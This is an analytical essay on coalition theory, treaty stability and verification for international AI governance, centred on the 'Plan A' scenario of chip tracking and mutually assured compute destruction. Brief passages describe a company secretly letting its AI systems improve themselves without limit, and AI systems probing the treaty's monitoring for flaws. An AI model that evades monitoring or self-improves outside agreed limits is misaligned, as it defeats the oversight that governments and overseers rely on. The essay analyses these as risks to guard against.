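Suppose again that Arland and Borena are rivals, and that Corvia is friendly to both, which is roughly Kazakhstan's position between Washington and Beijing. This triangle is unbalanced under both rules. It becomes balanced if the rivals make peace, which puts all three in one camp, or if Corvia turns against one of them, which produces two camps. The theory doesn't predict which will happen, or which rival Corvia would choose. A third camp would form only if Corvia turned against both, so middle powers would have to be hostile to both Washington and Beijing, not just want independence, to form their own federation.

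Corvia could also stop dealing with Borena without becoming hostile to it. Cartwright and Harary distinguish a hostile tie from no tie at all. With no tie between Corvia and Borena, there is no longer a triangle, so nothing is out of balance. A country does something similar when it lets its membership of one AI group lapse without joining any campaign against that group.

The early evidence for the theory concerned people's feelings. In an experiment that Cartwright and Harary discuss, subjects imagined 64 situations and rated how unpleasant each was. Unbalanced situations averaged 57 and balanced ones 46. When Cartwright and Harary excluded situations with a missing tie, the averages were 66 and 39. This is decent evidence that people dislike unbalanced relationships, but a government can tolerate them if it benefits from both sides. Pakistan has kept close ties with the United States and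 China for decades, including long periods when the two distrusted each other.

The theory also ignores how strong a tie is, and it has trouble with relationships that are friendly in one respect and hostile in another. Under a provisional rule that Cartwright and Harary suggest, two states with one friendly tie and one hostile tie are unbalanced even without a third state. This would apply to the United States and China, which have agreed to warn each other of AI accidents while one restricts chip sales to the other. A mixed order, in which the number of groups differs by function, would therefore count as unstable by definition. An analyst could draw a separate diagram for each function, but that would assume that a dispute over chips puts no pressure on the channel for accident warnings, when we want to find out whether it does.

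Cartwright and Harary measure how close a set of states is to balance by its degree of balance, the share of closed loops, of any length, that have an even number of hostile ties. Suppose Arland and Borena are rivals, and ten other countries are friendly to both but have no ties with one another. Each of the ten forms an unbalanced triangle with the two rivals, which makes ten unbalanced loops. Another 45 loops run from Arland through one of the ten to Borena and back through another. These contain only friendly ties, so they are balanced, and the degree of balance is 45 out of 55, or 82%. If only triangles count, which Cartwright and Harary also allow, it is zero. Whether the ten countries appear almost harmless or completely unstable therefore depends on how far ahead governments are assumed to look.

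### Landscape theory

The political scientists Robert Axelrod and D. Scott Bennett added size and strength of feeling in *A Landscape Theory of Aggregation* (1993). They gave every possible division of states into two sides a score, which they called its energy:

E = sum over all pairs of (sᵢ × sⱼ × pᵢⱼ × dᵢⱼ)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the sizes of the two states. Their affinity, pᵢⱼ, is positive if they tend to get on and negative if they don't. The distance, dᵢⱼ, is 0 if they are on the same side and 1 if they are on opposite sides. Separating friendly states therefore raises the energy and separating hostile ones lowers it, and both effects are greater for larger states.

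States move one at a time, each switching sides if that brings it closer to its friends and further from its enemies. Because affinity is mutual, every such move also lowers the total. The process stops when no single state can improve its position. There can be several such stopping points, so where the states end up may depend on where they started.

Suppose Arland has size 6, Borena 5 and Corvia 1. Arland and Borena are rivals with an affinity of −1, and Corvia has an affinity of +1 with each of them.

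| Division | Energy |
|---|---|
| All three together | 0 |
| Arland and Corvia against Borena | −30 + 5 = −25 |
| Borena and Corvia against Arland | −30 + 6 = −24 |
| Arland and Borena against Corvia | 6 + 5 = 11 |

Only the second division is stable, so Corvia joins Arland, the bigger of its two friends. If Corvia's affinity with Borena were 1.5 instead of 1, it would join Borena. Anyone who can measure affinity can therefore use the model to answer the question that structural balance left open.

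Axelrod and Bennett tested the theory on 17 European states before the Second World War. They estimated each state's size from 1936 data and scored affinity from ethnic conflicts, religion, border disputes, types of government and recent wars. Only two of the 65,536 ways to divide the states into two sides were stable. One set the Soviet Union and a few partners against most of Europe. The other, which had the lower energy, matched the wartime sides except for Poland and Portugal. The model put both with Germany, but Germany invaded Poland, and Portugal stayed neutral and later let Britain use bases in the Azores.

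This is an impressive result for such a simple formula. Only 154 of the 65,536 possible divisions come within two states of the real one, so a random guess would do as well about once in 425 tries, or about once in 210 if either of the model's two answers counted. But the result covers only one war, and the researchers knew how it had turned out when they chose what to include in affinity. The model also does not account for the pact between Germany and the Soviet Union, which lasted from August 1939 until June 1941, so a state that relied on the prediction in 1940 would have been badly wrong about who was helping whom.

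*Comment on 'A Landscape Theory of Aggregation'* (1998), published in the same journal, disputes the mathematics too. It argues that the model doesn't produce most of the results claimed for it, and reformulates the problem with tools from statistical physics. The European test is easier to defend than the general theory because it only requires checking a finite list of divisions.

The model's main weakness for studying AI blocs is that it allows at most two sides, so we can't use it to predict whether a third will form. If Corvia disliked both rivals, the model would place it with the one it disliked less. Extending the model to three sides is easy in principle, and a third would then form if the middle powers got on well with each other and badly with both leaders. That is unlikely, since they don't all fear the same country.

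Affinity would also be hard to score. India, Singapore and South Korea might fall on China's side if an analyst measured it by joint research papers, but on the American side if the analyst used defence ties.

### Self-enforcing agreements

Structural balance and landscape theory explain groups by who likes whom. Economists who study environmental treaties ask instead whether each member gains by staying. No world government exists to make states keep a treaty, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found in two models that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the problem.

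A simplified version has 20 identical states. Each can make one contribution, which lowers its own payoff by 4.5 but adds 1 to every state's payoff, including its own. For AI, a contribution might mean testing dangerous models thoroughly and holding them back until they are safe, which protects everyone. A state that contributes alone ends up 3.5 worse off, so no state will do it. If all 20 contribute, each gets 20 − 4.5 = 15.5. They would all like that outcome, but it is hard to sustain.

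Some of the states can now form a group that decides jointly. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) assumes that members do whatever is best for the group as a whole and keep their promises, so each state decides only whether to join. In a group of four, one contribution produces a total benefit of 4, which is less than its cost of 4.5, so no member contributes. In a group of five, the total benefit is 5, so all five contribute and each gets 5 − 4.5 = 0.5.

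That is a poor return, but no member will leave, because the remaining four would then stop contributing and the leaver would get nothing. No outsider will join either, because it already gets 5 without contributing and would get only 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 as a sixth member. The coalition therefore passes the two usual tests of stability, which VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* explains.

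A group of 20 fails the first test. If one state leaves, the other 19 still gain by contributing, so they keep contributing. The leaver gives up a benefit of 1 and saves 4.5, which raises its payoff from 15.5 to 19. Every other member has the same incentive, so members keep leaving until five are left.

| Arrangement | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets | Do members stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
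| One group of 5 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| One group of 10 | 5.5 | 9 | No |
| One group of 20 | 15.5 | 19 | No |
| Two groups of 5 | 5.5 | 5 | Yes |
| Four groups of 5 | 15.5 | 15 | Yes |

The stable group is the smallest one whose members gain by contributing, so its size depends on the cost of a contribution. If that cost were 19.5, a group of all 20 would be stable, but each member would gain only 0.5, for a total of 10. If all 20 contributed at a cost of 4.5, the total gain would be 310. Barrett proves this inverse relationship for a wider class of cases, in which nearly universal cooperation lasts only when it achieves little. The number of countries that sign an AI declaration is therefore weak evidence that it will achieve much.

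The result doesn't depend on the all-or-nothing choice. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, describes an earlier version of Barrett's model in which ten countries decide how much pollution to cut. The stable group has three members, who get 4,600 each, while the outsiders get 6,200 each. An outsider who joined would cut more and get only 5,600, so none joins. The agreement raises the world's total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation.

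### Two agreements instead of one

Two groups of five can exist side by side in the 20-state example. Each member gets 10 − 4.5 = 5.5. If one leaves, the rest of its group stops contributing but the other group continues, so the leaver would get only 5 and therefore stays. Two groups thus sustain ten contributions, while one sustains five. Merging them would be a mistake, because the other nine members would keep contributing if one left, so each would gain by leaving.

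Asheim, Froyn and colleagues (2006), in *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control*, reached a similar conclusion with a model in which countries repeatedly face the same choice. Two regional climate agreements could sustain more participants than one global treaty and leave some countries better off and none worse off. The countries in the model are identical, and each can join only the agreement for its own region.

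Whether this supports having two AI blocs depends on how the benefits add up. In *International environmental agreements with asymmetric countries*, Hagen and Eisenack (2014) found that a second agreement increases the total, as in the example, when each contribution is worth as much as the last. If each is worth less than the one before, a second agreement adds nothing, because one group holds back once the other has done enough. They suggest that the encouraging result in the Asheim model may come mostly from its assumption of constant benefits.

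Some AI work clearly has falling benefits. If one group publishes a good method for checking data centres, a second group gains little by developing another. Restraint may work the other way. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger everyone, one country's restraint achieves little unless every other country that could build one also holds back. Suppose that in the 20-state example nobody benefits unless all 20 contribute. If they all do, each gets 15.5, and a state that leaves gets nothing, so the group of 20 becomes stable. Having nobody contribute is also stable, since no state can change the outcome alone. The case for a global ban assumes this kind of problem. The argument also requires governments to believe both that the danger is real and that the others will take part.

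The regional climate agreements also weren't rivals, since both cut emissions that harmed everyone. Suppose instead that contributions build military AI, and that each one benefits every member of the contributor's group by 1 and harms every other state by 1. With two groups of five, a member gets 5 − 5 − 4.5 = −4.5, where the 4.5 is its own contribution. That is worse than if neither group existed, but the member stays because it would get −5 if its own group stopped contributing. The ten outsiders get −10 each and would do better to join either group. Two blocs can therefore be stable even when every state would be better off without them.

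Equal blocs may not stay equal in this version. If all 20 states were split into two groups of ten, a member that switched would raise its payoff from −4.5 to −2.5 because it would then be in the larger group. The next state to follow would gain even more. This is close to Amodei's hope that a leading coalition will attract one country after another. In practice, the United States and China are the least likely to switch, and some countries would rather support the weaker side than let the stronger one dominate them.

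Other economists are less pessimistic about large groups. *Pareto-Efficient Climate Agreements Can Always Be Renegotiation-Proof* (Asheim and Holtsmark, 2008) shows that even an agreement with broad participation can last if governments care enough about the future. The punishments for breaking it can be designed so that the countries imposing them would not all prefer to forgive and start again. Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg also find much larger stable groups when countries differ and look several moves ahead. A government thinking of leaving would then consider who might follow it, instead of assuming that everyone else stays. Barrett's finding that stable groups are small therefore applies to one kind of agreement and is not a general rule.

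### Unequal states and side payments

Treating all 20 states as identical is especially misleading for AI, because two countries have most of the compute. Suppose the United States and China each gain 3 from every contribution, while the other 18 states still gain 1. Neither power would contribute alone, since a contribution costs 4.5. As a coalition, they gain a combined 6 from each contribution, so both contribute. Each then gains 3 from its own contribution and 3 from the other's, for a net gain of 6 − 4.5 = 1.5. If either left, the other would stop contributing, so the pair is stable. No third state would join, because its contribution would cost it 4.5 and gain it only 1. This fits a US–Chinese agreement that benefits other states without including them, and it would count as a global federation even with only two members.

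Two coalitions, one led by the United States and one by China, can also be stable if the leaders pay their partners. In an American group with two ordinary partners, each contribution brings the group a total benefit of 5, more than its cost of 4.5. But each partner gets only 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, so neither would join without payment. The United States gets 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, so it can pay each partner 2, leaving all three with 0.5. Nobody gains by leaving, because the others would then stop contributing. China could lead a similar group at the same time, and every member of both groups would still prefer to stay.

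The same assumptions thus allow either one agreement between the two powers or two coalitions, one led by each. The model can rule out some arrangements, but it doesn't predict which of the stable ones governments will reach. That could depend on which is negotiated first, or on whether the two leaders are talking to each other.

Payments can be chips, investment or training. In *Side-payments*, Sælen used countries' emissions, wealth, population and vulnerability to simulate when a small climate club could grow by paying new members. A leader has to find the money, and partners may wait for a better offer. Partners must also trust that payments will continue after they have done their part, and the June cutoff of Anthropic's models made that harder to trust.

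### Benefits for members and penalties for outsiders

So far, every state has received the benefits, whether or not it contributed. A group can grow much larger if it offers something that only members get, such as time on a shared data centre. A state that leaves the group of 20 saves 4.5 and loses 1, so it will stay if leaving also means losing a members-only benefit worth more than 3.5. With such a benefit, a group of any size can be stable.

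Each member's benefit may shrink as the group grows. Suppose the data centre provides access worth 36 in total, split equally. Ten members get 3.6 each, just enough to keep them. With eleven, each share falls below 3.3 and somebody leaves. Two groups with a data centre each could then include all 20 states, while one group with a single centre could not. Benefits that are used up by sharing, such as chips and computing time, therefore favour several limited clubs. A common testing standard favours one large group, because it usually becomes more useful as more countries adopt it.

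Penalties for outsiders work the same way as benefits for members. In the 20-state example, a trade restriction that lowered each outsider's payoff by more than 3.5 would keep all 20 states in the coalition. According to Barrett, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a similar deterrent. It restricts trade between members and non-members, and nearly every country belongs to it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such deterrent.

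A penalty has to be believable, though, and it also hurts the countries that impose it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommends separate but linked agreements on different parts of the problem. *Contrasting future paths for an evolving global climate regime* similarly concludes that several smaller agreements would probably achieve more than a single one, although a single one might be more cost-effective. For AI, the United States could believably refuse chips to a small country, but it would find it much harder to punish the Netherlands, because its own chip suppliers need Dutch lithography machines.

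None of the three models lets a state belong to two groups at once, so none can explain why a country would. Suppose membership of the American group is worth a net 6 to a country, and membership of the Chinese group a net 4. If both groups allow it, the country will join both and get 10. If the American group banned double membership, the country would leave the Chinese group. But if the American group were worth only 2, the ban would make the country leave the American group instead.

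## Whether an agreement can hold after trust is gone

Barrett assumes in his coalition models that members keep their promises. Enemies can't assume that of each other, so an agreement between them lasts only if each side does better by complying than by cheating. That depends on how much a side gains by cheating, how soon the other side notices, and how long both expect the agreement to last.

### How quickly cheating must come to light

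Suppose Arland and Borena agree to limit AI training. The numbers are invented. In each period, each country gets R = 3 if both comply and P = 1 if both cheat, and a country that cheats alone gets T = 5. Both value a payoff in the next period at d = 0.9 times the same payoff now. If Arland starts cheating, Borena finds out after L periods, and both cheat from then on.

Arland therefore gains 2 a period until Borena finds out and loses 2 a period ever after. It does better by complying if

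dᴸ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The right side is 2/4 = 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48, the agreement holds if Borena takes at most six periods to notice.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance each period that relations collapse for an unrelated reason, such as a clash at sea, and that both countries cheat from then on, regardless of what happened before. This risk makes future cooperation worth less to Arland, so d falls to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and Borena has only four periods.

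| Chance per period that relations collapse | d | Longest delay before detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 6 periods |
| 5% | 0.855 | 4 periods |
| 10% | 0.81 | 3 periods |
| 20% | 0.72 | 2 periods |
| 45% | 0.495 | Not even 1 period |

The more likely a breakdown is, the faster verification has to be. This is awkward because inspectors usually get less access as relations worsen.

Monitoring must be accurate as well as fast, because a false alarm that makes Borena retaliate permanently does as much damage as a collapse in relations. Suppose Borena can choose between two monitoring systems, with no other risk of collapse. One takes four periods to detect cheating and is never wrong. The other takes two, but in a quarter of all periods it reports cheating that hasn't happened. The agreement holds with the slower system but fails with the faster one, because the false alarms lower d to 0.675,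 and 0.675² is only 0.46.

How quickly Borena must detect cheating also depends on how much Arland gains from it. If hidden cheating raised Arland's payoff only from 3 to 3.2, the agreement could hold even if Borena took 15 periods to notice, despite the 5% risk of collapse. If cheating raised the payoff to 9, Borena would have to notice within one period. Designers of an agreement can therefore speed up detection or make cheating less rewarding.

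The example assumes that Borena can still respond once it discovers the cheating. A country that secretly reached superintelligence might leave its rival no chance to respond. An agreement about AI would then need to expose cheating before it succeeded, or take away what the cheat had gained.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, attempts both. In its scenario, Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its authors, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, recommend the plan but do not predict it. They give something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments follow the plan.

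The deal starts with advanced AI chips, as Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design or make these chips, so Washington and Beijing would order them to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check. Sales records would help trace older chips. The authors think the two governments could find 98.5% of them and move them into licensed data centres, which each side's auditors could inspect.

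Monitoring equipment would show what these data centres were doing. Alexander says the equipment would take one or two years to prepare. The first batch would cost less than $10 billion, according to 80,000 Hours, and the equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

Companies would also have to publish how they train their models, while conversations with customers would stay private. Open research should make dangerous methods easier to spot. It would also let other companies and countries catch up, which is meant to prevent a monopoly on advanced AI. Each government would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator. The two countries would together raise a ceiling on AI capabilities, pause at the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s, and go further only once researchers knew how to make it safe.

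The agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed also relies on tracking chips because the parties don't trust each other, but it would ban more training outright. Plan A lets compute grow enormously, so it needs a way to take that compute back if the deal fails.

Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would put its new data centres where its rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. American ones would go to Mongolia, and Chinese ones to Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they regularly received encrypted "continue" messages from the rival. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states only threaten to sabotage each other's projects, whereas under Plan A they would agree in advance to make sabotage easy.

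The authors plan for the agreement to collapse because they think that is likely in the long run. Alexander cites the New START treaty, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. He concludes that the two governments should make AI safe within a decade or two, before their agreement collapses.

### A collapse, step by step

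Suppose the deal has run for several years when an American company in Mongolia secretly lets its AI systems improve themselves without limit. If everything worked as planned, the collapse would go roughly like this:

1. Monitoring equipment shows activity that the company hasn't declared, and Chinese auditors report it to Beijing.
2. American officials call it a fault or a misunderstanding. The two presidents talk but don't settle the matter.
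3. China stops sending "continue" messages, and the American chips shut down.
4. If the company has disabled this mechanism, China destroys the data centres.
5. The United States responds by shutting down or destroying China's data centres in Canada.
6. Each side also destroys the other's new chip factories and robot-run industry, which the deal has confined to special zones. Otherwise they could quickly replace the lost chips.
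7. Both countries take their older chips out of storage and start racing again.

If the agreement collapsed, the countries wouldn't return to exactly where they began, because nobody can destroy published research. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the shares of compute in the scenario. In 2040 the United States has 35%, China 20% and everyone else 45%. The older chips in storage are split 80% to the United States, 8% to China and 12% to everyone else. A full collapse would therefore reduce China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth, but China would keep everything it had learned about building AI.

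### The danger of idle compute

Without steps 3 to 6, the world would be in much more danger than if it had never made the deal. Forethought compares the unused potential to dry tinder piled up near a fire. In the scenario, compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

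These figures are probably too high. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some research steps take time however many chips are available. More chips won't shorten an experiment that has to run for a week, for example. If such waiting took up a tenth of the original year, the explosion would take at least 36 days, even in 2040. That is still ten times as fast as before, and auditors would have much less time than in 2030.

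Banned methods would accumulate along with compute, because companies would have to publish new methods even when governments banned their use. A cheater could then adopt all of them at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start their own intelligence explosion.

Compliance would thus become harder to enforce each year. In the terms of the repeated game, T would rise while the time to detect cheating shrank. Forethought is also unsure that monitoring would work against a cheater with millions of expert-level AI systems looking for flaws in the monitoring. It suggests that AI systems everywhere should have safeguards against helping to find such flaws.

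Forethought leans towards banning new chips and chip factories at first, while letting developers improve their software slowly. If the deal collapsed, there would be no huge stock of chips to destroy. Governments could also switch to Plan A later, whereas switching from Plan A to this approach would mean giving up chips they already had. But better software is easier to steal than a data centre, and it may produce AI whose reasoning people can't follow. Forethought considers this a serious drawback and isn't sure which approach is safer.

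A reader who discussed the plan with the AI Futures Project suggested a more drastic option, in which governments would dismantle the chip supply chain, including the most advanced lithography machines. The reader expects that rebuilding it and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time for a new agreement. One author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. The drawback is that a secret project with 100,000 chips could be decisive if almost no data centres remained, though it would matter little if there were many.

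Both alternatives suit rivals who expect to fall out better than Plan A does, because they limit the damage from a collapse without requiring anyone to destroy anything when it happens. Their main weakness is secret projects. Plan A estimates that 1.5% of chips could stay hidden, but that a project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that such a project would win at less than 10% and concludes that it wouldn't be worth starting. But as one reader objected, China might gain from cheating even if the project failed, since the deal would have slowed the United States in the meantime.

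### Would a government carry out the threat?

Forethought's greatest worry is that the side that was cheated would decide not to retaliate. Fear of retaliation prevents a first strike in nuclear deterrence, but here it would protect the side that cheated. If the United States broke the agreement, this fear would discourage China from destroying American data centres, because the United States would then destroy China's.

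By the time China discovered the cheating, American developers might have copied their best model to a safe place. Destroying the data centres would then do China certain and enormous harm without clearly stopping the United States. It would also leave China with a smaller share of the world's remaining compute. Suppose the destruction would do China 40 points of harm, and an American superintelligence, controlled or not, would do it 200. China would gain by acting only if this cut the chance of an American superintelligence by more than 20 percentage points. If China spent a few days unsure whether it would, that could give the United States enough time to win.

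The threat is harder to believe because by 2040 the zones on the target list would contain most of the physical economy. Forethought points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to relax controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against destroying factories and robots. New presidents might also fear AI less than those who signed the deal.

One possible fix is to have highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without a human decision. That would remove the hesitation, but any false alarm would cause an economic disaster. It would also contradict the understanding Bessent reported in November that humans must take part in military decisions.

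Withholding "continue" messages is a more believable threat than bombing. It requires no attack, and a government could do it to a single data centre for a day and then restore service. Small penalties like this might deter minor cheating. But governments could also use them in a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan. A country that had suffered a few shutdowns would have good reason to look for a way to run its data centres without the messages.

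### Deciding what counts as a breach

Plan A describes in detail how each country could see and destroy the other's compute, but not how they would settle a disagreement before resorting to destruction. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, illustrates the gap with an episode from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while people use it. Chinese regulators approve it. American regulators are alarmed, because tests done before a model's release would not show what it might learn afterward. The American president calls Xi, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

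In effect, the more powerful side decides. The essay contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength. According to the essay, the missing procedure is probably not an oversight, because two members have no one to break a tie and neither leader would want to give that power to other countries.

One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better design, but that even without one, open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present. The critic answered that the lack of structure could stop governments from signing, because they would be accepting a definite danger, that a rival could cripple their economy at will, to avoid one that seems vague and uncertain.

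The critic's argument is stronger. A formal procedure could set out what happens while the two leaders disagree, even though it wouldn't remove the conflict and either leader can block a decision under the MIRI agreement. For instance, it might let either country suspend a disputed method in both countries for 60 days while scientists examine it. In the 2031 dispute, the Chinese company would have lost two months, but neither president would have had to threaten anything. Either side could abuse such a rule, so it would need a limit, such as three suspensions a year.

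Governments could also agree in advance on which events should lead to tighter limits. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests triggers such as unemployment above 25% or a super-pandemic, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. People who expect AI to be harmless could accept such triggers because they don't expect them to occur. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, since developers have often passed supposed red lines without much thought.

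### The temptation to move first

A government that fears its rival is about to cheat may decide to cheat first. Suppose a country would lose 100 points if it complied while its rival broke the deal and won the race, 60 if both broke the deal at the same time, and 20 from retaliation if it alone broke the deal. If both comply, they lose nothing. The country does better by breaking the deal if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above one in three.

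As idle compute builds up, the loss from coming second grows. If it rises from 100 to 180, the threshold for abandoning the deal falls to one in seven. A rumour that both governments would have ignored in 2030 could then end the deal in 2035, even though neither had become more aggressive.

Clear evidence would help calm such fears. In the discussion below the critical essay, its author notes that radar can show whether anyone has launched nuclear missiles, and that each side knows the other can see this. Signs of an AI breakout would be much less clear. Leaders might have to depend on experts who disagree about whether a new method is dangerous.

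A government with no interest in AI safety might also be tempted to carry out the threat. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's, it might gain by destroying both countries' compute. Chinese leaders might fear that an unstable American president would do so on impulse. Buterin sees it as an advantage that a country couldn't shut down its rival's AI and keep its own. But this deters an attack only if both countries would suffer about equally.

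### Canada, Mongolia and the other countries involved

The host countries have an unusually dangerous role. Canada would have to let China build huge data centres on its territory and then let the United States destroy them, while Mongolia would have to let the United States build them and China destroy them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats these countries as convenient locations, when they have interests of their own. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands also have their own interests, and could all demand security guarantees, technology or exemptions in return for their cooperation.

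Mowshowitz quotes one critic, Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if the stated reason was that Canada is a "soft target" for the United States. Mowshowitz replies that this isn't an especially hard part of the problem if the deal makes economic sense for Canada.

Money might win over the voters at first, but the hosts could still change their minds. A Canadian government that depended on the jobs and taxes might refuse to let American forces in. Mongolia, which lies between China and Russia, could hardly stop a Chinese attack, but it could cut off the data centres' electricity during a dispute over rent. So each host could disrupt the balance between the two leaders without joining either side. Corvia, the imagined host from earlier, had to choose whom to serve when its members fell out, while a host under Plan A would have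 to decide whether to allow an attack on its own soil.

A successful middle-power federation would also weaken a system that depends on two countries watching each other. Forethought asks where Europe's data centres would go if Europe caught up in AI. If some were within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country could shut down all of Europe's compute alone. China and Europe could then cheat together, and the United States could not stop them.

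### When the leading members go to war

If Washington and Beijing merely suspended talks, much of Plan A would keep running. Auditors could stay at their posts, and computers could keep sending "continue" messages. But the two countries couldn't agree to raise the ceiling on AI, so companies that had expected steady progress would press their governments to leave the agreement. Broad sanctions would do more damage unless they exempted auditors, spare parts for the monitoring equipment and payments to the hosts.

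In a war, neither government could leave the enemy in control of its data centres. Each would expect to lose them in the first hours, so it would want to disable the switches before the fighting started. This would look to the other side just like preparation for an intelligence explosion. A crisis over Taiwan could therefore lead to the destruction of compute before any fighting began.

If the destruction worked on both sides, the war would begin with most of the world's newest AI hardware gone, which would at least slow a wartime race. It would be far worse if only one side saved its data centres. On the scenario's figures for 2040, an American government that kept all its compute would have tens of thousands of times as much as China would have if it were left with only its stored chips.

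War would also end the inspections. Any remaining agreement would depend on what each side could check by satellite, by spying or by examining things the other had made public.

| Duty | What an enemy could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Build no new large data centres or chip factories | Construction, cooling units and power lines | Underground sites and many small ones |
| Keep existing data centres switched off | Heat and electricity use | A small part of a site still running |
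| Train no model above an agreed size | Very little | Whether chips are training a model or serving users |
| Publish all AI research | Whether papers still appear | Anything left out of them |
| Publish no dangerous open-weight models | The models themselves | Models shared in secret |
| Warn of serious accidents | Whether a warning matches its own records | Accidents that haven't reached it |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear weapons | Almost nothing | How officers actually make decisions |

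An agreement that is easy to check can still fail in war, because war raises the reward for cheating and makes the future less certain. In the repeated game, a payoff of 9 for cheating and a 20% chance of collapse each period would end the agreement even if the other side noticed the cheating after one period. A duty that requires a country to give up something important in wartime will probably fail, however easy it is to check.

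The ban on publishing dangerous open-weight models therefore has the best chance of surviving a loss of trust. A government gives up little by keeping such a model private, and both sides would be in danger if terrorists or a third country used it. If one side published a model, the other could download and test it within days, but by then the test would only help to assign blame.

Accident warnings also take little effort, but each side would have military reasons to hide its accidents, as in the example of Arland and Borena's hotline. A neutral country might pass on messages and compare the two sides' records. Canada would be a poor choice because it is an American ally.

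A limit on construction, by contrast, would be very burdensome to obey, but it would give the other side more time to respond to a violation than a limit on training would. A company can benefit from a forbidden training run within weeks of starting it, while a large data centre takes many months to build, and satellites could reveal it before it began operating. Outsiders could also estimate how much electricity it would use, as Epoch AI did for Horinger.

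Negotiators who wanted a rule to keep working after inspections ended could therefore limit the number of large sites and their electricity supply, as well as the size of training runs. Such a rule would weaken as training became more efficient. If training keeps becoming three times as efficient each year, a site of fixed capacity could do the equivalent of 81 times as much after four years. The two sides would have to negotiate tighter limits regularly, which they could not do during a war.

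## What happened to shared technical organisations when relations broke down

Rival states have shared laboratories, satellites and arms inspections, and their record is the closest thing we have to evidence of how a global AI federation would fare if diplomatic relations broke down. We can compare the cases by what the states shared, which of them could leave without losing much, what stopped when relations worsened and what continued.

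### Two satellite networks in the Cold War

The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 to carry international telephone calls and television by satellite. The American company Comsat managed the network. Votes depended on investment, which at first gave Comsat about 61% of them. The Soviet Union stayed out, and in 1971 it and eight allies founded a rival, Intersputnik, which gave each member one vote. By then Intelsat had around 80 members.

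The superpowers therefore had no joint network to lose, but they shared technical rules. Satellites interfere with each other unless their owners agree on frequencies and orbits, and both superpowers did this through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. They also moved their crisis hotline onto satellites. From 1978 it used one circuit through Intelsat and another through Soviet Molniya satellites, so neither government had to rely entirely on the other's equipment.

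Intelsat tried to limit competition by requiring members to consult it before using another international satellite system, so that it could judge whether this would harm it economically. Its findings weren't binding, and a few countries, including Algeria, used both networks. Moscow joined Intelsat in 1991. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, and the Luxembourg company SES bought it in 2025. Intersputnik still operates from Moscow. The two networks competed for two decades without forcing every country to choose, which is a mildly encouraging precedent for Kazakhstan.

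### CERN and Dubna

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was founded in 1954. Two years later the Soviet Union and its allies set up the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, north of Moscow. The two laboratories soon began exchanging scientists. In 1967 CERN agreed to supply equipment for a Soviet accelerator at Serpukhov, then the most powerful in the world, and its physicists ran experiments there in return. That work continued after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968.

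Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 did far more damage. Within weeks, CERN's governing Council promised to observe the sanctions on Russia, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024). It also took CERN's scientists off Dubna's committees, stopped joint events, ruled out new projects and suspended Dubna's observer status (CERN Council, 2022).

After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN at first let the Russian institutes already working on its experiments stay. Its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus ran for five years and renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' notice. In December 2023, the CERN Council decided to let them end (CERN, 2023). Cooperation stopped on 27 June 2024 for Belarus and on 30 November 2024 for Russia, 33 months after the invasion.

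The break hurt the Russian institutes far more than it hurt CERN. Before the invasion, about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia, including several hundred from Dubna, worked at CERN, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*. That was roughly 6% of a community of around 17,000. CERN could manage without them, while the Russian institutes lost access to the world's most powerful collider. In September, The Moscow Times (2024) reported that the final decision affected some 500 people, about 90 of whom had moved to laboratories elsewhere to continue their work.

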